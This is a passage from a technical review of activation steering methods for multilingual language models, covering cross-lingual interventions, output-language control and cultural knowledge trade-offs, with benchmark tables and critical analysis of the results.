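In Llama, steering closed 65% to 80% of the gap to examples in the question's language. Kirtane and Huang repeated the mathematics test with three random seeds and found an average gain of 5.3 points (95% confidence interval: 3.0 to 7.8).

Part of the gain from steering does not depend on choosing the right language. On MGSM, Llama scored 61.0% without steering, 62.4% with random vectors of the same length, 62.1% with the most distant language's vector, 63.6% with the nearest language's vector and 65.9% with the language's own vector. Almost any disturbance of the English examples therefore helped a little, perhaps by weakening their influence on the answer, but about 3.5 of the 4.9 points depended on using the language's own vector. Results for single languages are much less certain. The percentages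 imply 84 test questions per language, so the French vector's apparent advantage over the German one on German questions (76.2% against 75.0%) is a difference of one question.

The vectors do not seem to contain knowledge of the task. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors computed from XNLI raised accuracy on MGSM from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly more than vectors computed from MGSM did. The vectors also reflect known relationships between languages: Hindi is closest to Urdu, and Catalan is closest to Galician.

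When Llama first translated the English examples itself, it scored 66.1% on MGSM, about the same as with steering, but it generated 324 extra tokens per question on average. The vector's main practical advantage here is therefore that it takes less computation. The examples kept their reasoning in English throughout, so the experiment does not show that steering helps a model reason in Basque or Thai.

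### Moving other languages towards English

The opposite shift moves a question in another language towards English, where the model usually performs best. Lim and colleagues did this with a vector. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, had already used a matrix, which can shift different inputs in different ways. They called the method INCLINE. For each layer and language, they used 500 pairs of translated sentences to find the matrix W that best predicts the English state from the other one:

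W = argmin Σ ‖W h(source) − h(English)‖²

h ← h + α W h

Wang and colleagues changed only the state at the last input token, at every layer, and chose α between −1 and 1 for each language and task. Training took about three minutes. The table gives average accuracy in percent, mostly for BLOOMZ-7B, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions. For MGSM, they used a version of Llama 2 trained on mathematics.

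| Task | Unmodified | Fixed vector | INCLINE | Google Translate into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (XCOPA) | 61.6 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 73.3 |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 75.0 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| Ambiguous pronouns (XWinograd) | 57.1 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| Common sense (XCSQA) | 47.4 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 58.5 |
| Inference (XNLI) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 48.1 | 50.7 |
| Facts (MZsRE) | 40.0 | 42.9 | 43.2 | 73.6 |
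| Mathematics (MGSM) | 39.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 46.7 |

INCLINE, which shifts a model's hidden states, improved on the unmodified model in every task. Its largest gain was 5.0 points, on story endings, but it beat a fixed vector there by only 1.8 points. Translating the question into English worked better than INCLINE on five of the seven tasks, and scored 30 points higher on the one testing facts. Shifting hidden states therefore provides only part of the benefit of asking in English.

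Two details make it harder to attribute the gains to help from English. First, the best α for Chinese on story endings was negative, so subtracting the predicted English state worked better than adding it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best value depends on how closely a language is related to English, but that does not explain why moving away from English would help. Second, some of the largest gains came from models that had scored far below chance. Mistral's accuracy on Swahili stories rose from 2.6% to 25.7%, although guessing between two endings would give 50%. It had probably failed to give a usable answer to most questions, so steering may have improved the form of its answers more than its understanding.

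INCLINE needs a separate matrix for every pair of languages. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) proposes one matrix for all languages, which also removes the need to identify the question's language first.

### Bringing all languages closer together

An intervention can make a model's representations of different languages more alike without moving them towards English. In *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found the individual feed-forward neurons whose activity best predicts that a text is in a given language, such as Spanish. They then fixed those neurons at their average value for Spanish, whatever the input, and compared the last-layer states of 22 languages before and after.

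The representations of all the languages moved to a new region, rather than to where Spanish had been, and lay closer together there. Averaged over interventions for five languages, the cosine distance between languages fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in Aya, from 0.72 to 0.17 in BLOOM and from 0.85 to 0.56 in PolyLM. Perplexity rose, so the models became worse at predicting ordinary text.

A smaller distance is weak evidence of better alignment. Neurons with fixed values contribute the same amount to every text, and adding the same amount to any two vectors makes them look more alike. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (3, 3) to both raises it to 0.96. Sundar and colleagues therefore also tested retrieval, in which the closest sentence in another language has to be the correct translation. With the Spanish neurons fixed and Spanish sentences as queries, the median improvement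 was 32% in Aya, 14% in BLOOM and 0.5% in PolyLM. These gains are harder to attribute to a shared addition, since it brings wrong translations closer too. The method also worked for most of the other languages they targeted, so the target language doesn't have to be English.

### Higher accuracy in the wrong language

If a shift towards English raises a model's mathematics score, the model may have started to answer in English. A test that scores only the final number would count this as a success. *Steering the Language Axis* found that steering towards English was much easier than steering away from it, so this risk is considerable.

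Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, checked for this on MGSM in eleven languages. They found the directions in which Qwen2.5-7B's states differ most between translations, and changed only the part of each state that lies along them:

h ← h − λ P h

As before, P keeps only that part. In their standard version, λ is positive in the middle layers, where it weakens differences between languages, and negative near the output, where it strengthens them. They tried 37 variants and scored the answers in percent:

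| Variant | Correct | In the question's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.8 | 99.8 | 62.6 |
| Ten directions (highest accuracy) | 65.8 | 80.6 | 53.8 |
| One direction (highest on both) | 64.5 | 99.3 | 64.2 |

The variant with the highest accuracy scored almost nine points lower on answers that were both correct and in the right language. The best variant by this stricter measure gained 1.6 points, but it was the best of 37, so chance may account for some of the gain.

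The researchers then changed the prompt instead of the model's states. The problem stayed in its original language, but the worked examples and the cue for the answer were in English or Chinese. In Qwen2.5-7B, the English version raised accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered the share of answers in the question's language by 65 points. The Chinese version raised accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered that share by 95. In another model, GLM-Z1, they combined English examples with an explicit request to answer in the question's language. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.6%, and the share of answers in the right language rose from 94.5% to 97.0%. This prompt did better than any of the 37 edits to Qwen's states, although the models differ.

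Even after the researchers completely removed the chosen directions, a newly trained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. So an improvement after such an edit is not evidence that the model worked without information about the language.

*Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capability of LLMs and LVLMs through Representation Engineering* (2025) uses two vectors intended to avoid the drift. The first moves the model's hidden state towards English in a middle layer, and the second moves it back to the original language in a later layer.

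### Making the model answer in the requested language

Language vectors can also correct the output language directly. Models sometimes answer in a language nobody asked for, especially when the question is in one language and the requested answer in another. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) averaged the states for the same sentences in many languages. They subtracted the overall average from each language's own, which gave a vector r for each language, and steered with

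h ← h + α (r(target) − r(source)) / ‖r(target) − r(source)‖

The overall average cancels in this difference, so the result is an ordinary language vector between any two languages, scaled to length α, with no special role for English. They applied it at every layer and to every token except the first.

In one test, they asked questions in seven languages other than English and requested answers in a different language. An answer counted as correct only if it was in the requested language:

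| Model | Lines in the requested language, before | After | Correct answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% | 93.7% | 16.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0% | 88.1% | 27.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 76.1% | 17.9% | 27.4% |

Steering nearly tripled the share of Llama's lines that were in the requested language but increased its correct answers by only half, so many of the additional answers in the right language were wrong. A version with a small component trained on 4,400 examples raised Llama's correct answers to 40.6%.

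When the question and answer were in the same language, the models rarely chose the wrong language, so steering had less room to help. It lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% and barely changed the other two models' accuracy. An earlier method lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 points. On a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge, steering changed Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

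The damage can be greater when the model has to write longer text. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B translate English sentences while steering it with a single sparse autoencoder feature, chosen because it is much more active in one language than in others. With steering towards German, 97% of the outputs were in German, compared with 100% when the prompt named the language instead. But BLEU, which measures overlap with a correct translation, was 18.3 with steering and 37.6 with the prompt. The steered translations were mostly right, but the model then continued with meaningless text.

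Steering and prompting worked best together when Llama read an English passage and question and had to answer in another language. For German, each method alone produced 27% correct answers, and the combination produced 60%. For Chinese, the figures were 46% with steering, 13% with the prompt and 55% with both. Zwirner and colleagues used only 100 questions per language and reported results for the best feature, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the German increase is too large to be sampling error.

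### A rule for choosing the layer

Most researchers find a good layer by trying many. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a way to predict it from the language vectors alone. For each of 21 languages, the researchers subtracted the average state of all the other languages from that language's average. They calculated the correlation between every two of these vectors and took the eigenvalues λ of the resulting table, which measure how much of the pattern lies along each of its main directions. The rule uses the share of the largest:

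f = λ(max) / Σ λ

The value of f would be 1 if all the vectors lay along one line and close to 0 if they spread evenly over many directions. The researchers use f to measure how much the languages share and 1 − f to measure how distinct they are. They steer at layers where f is about 0.5, reasoning that a layer needs enough common structure to keep the text fluent and enough distinct structure to select a language.

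A high f more likely means that the languages are spread out along one main axis, for instance by script, than that they share a direction. Each of the 21 vectors compares one language with the others, so they cannot all point the same way. The rule could still pick useful layers because of this spread.

To test steering between languages, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to translate English sentences. They wrote the prompt in one language and steered the model towards another. They trained their own sparse autoencoders on text in all 21 languages and added the steering vectors to the autoencoders' features. A COMET score is a trained model's estimate of translation quality, and higher is better.

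| Model | Layer | Selected by the rule | Output in the steered language | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 6 | no | 0.0% | 4.1 |
| Gemma | 14 | yes | 54.4% | 73.6 |
| Gemma | 23 | yes | 24.3% | 58.2 |
| Gemma | 32 | no | 17.1% | 47.4 |
| Gemma | 40 | no | 0.0% | 9.3 |
| Llama | 6 | no | 54.2% | 39.8 |
| Llama | 13 | yes | 58.2% | 66.3 |
| Llama | 15 | yes | 57.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama | 19 | no | 24.1% | 68.7 |
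| Llama | 25 | no | 0.1% | 11.3 |

The best results are at layers that the rule selects, but the test was coarse because the researchers tried only five layers per model, and steering at layer 23 in Gemma produced the target language less than a quarter of the time. They also used the same steering strength for every layer of a model, so another layer might have done better at a different strength. Autoencoders trained only on English text gave similar results. At layer 15 in Llama, steering with them produced the target language slightly more often (60.9%), with slightly worse translations (71.6).

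Without steering, Gemma translated into the language of the prompt 75.5% of the time, with a COMET score of 85.1, and Llama did so 91.1% of the time, with a score of 83.6. These tasks were easier than the steered ones, in which steering had to override a prompt in a different language. Even so, a user who can write the prompt in the desired language has little reason to steer.

The best layers to steer also depend on how many a researcher steers at once. When Sterz and colleagues steered all but one of Qwen's layers, skipping a different layer each time, skipping one near the beginning or the end did the most harm. This fits the idea that the middle layers represent languages more similarly, but a rule for steering a single layer may not apply to steering all of them.

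### What else comes with English

If a model answers Korean questions better when its states resemble English ones, it may also give answers that suit English speakers. For example, it might give a Korean speaker the wrong emergency number, since the right one depends on the country. Language models already tend to do better on facts from Western contexts, according to research that Schut and colleagues cite.

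Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) measured this drawback in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*. They steered a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model towards English, using the method of Lim and colleagues at layer 20, and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One set of questions covered general knowledge, where the answer should be the same in every language. The other covered everyday culture, and the researchers removed phrases such as "in Greece" so that the model had to infer the country from the language.

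Steering raised accuracy on general knowledge by 0.3 points on average but lowered it on the cultural questions. The researchers also tested three training methods that bring languages closer together. The mildest, training on translated instructions and answers, raised general knowledge accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered cultural accuracy less than steering did. Another raised general knowledge accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered cultural accuracy by 3.4, the largest cultural loss of any method.

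The cultural test assumes that each language corresponds to one country, which is not always reasonable. For Spanish, the expected answer is the one for Spain, so a model that gave the Mexican answer would be marked wrong. The test also covers only facts and customs, so it does not measure whether steering towards English makes a model's opinions or values more American.

Han and colleagues found that steering for general knowledge worked best in the middle layers, while steering for local answers worked best in deeper layers. Applying a different vector at each depth improved both scores, but some of the cultural loss remained.

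Models often fail to give a local answer that they can produce when the question names the country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) made culture vectors by taking a model's states for questions that name the country and subtracting its states for questions that don't. On five-choice questions about Bangladesh, accuracy was 42% when the question did not name the country, 72% with the vector, and 86% when the question named the country.
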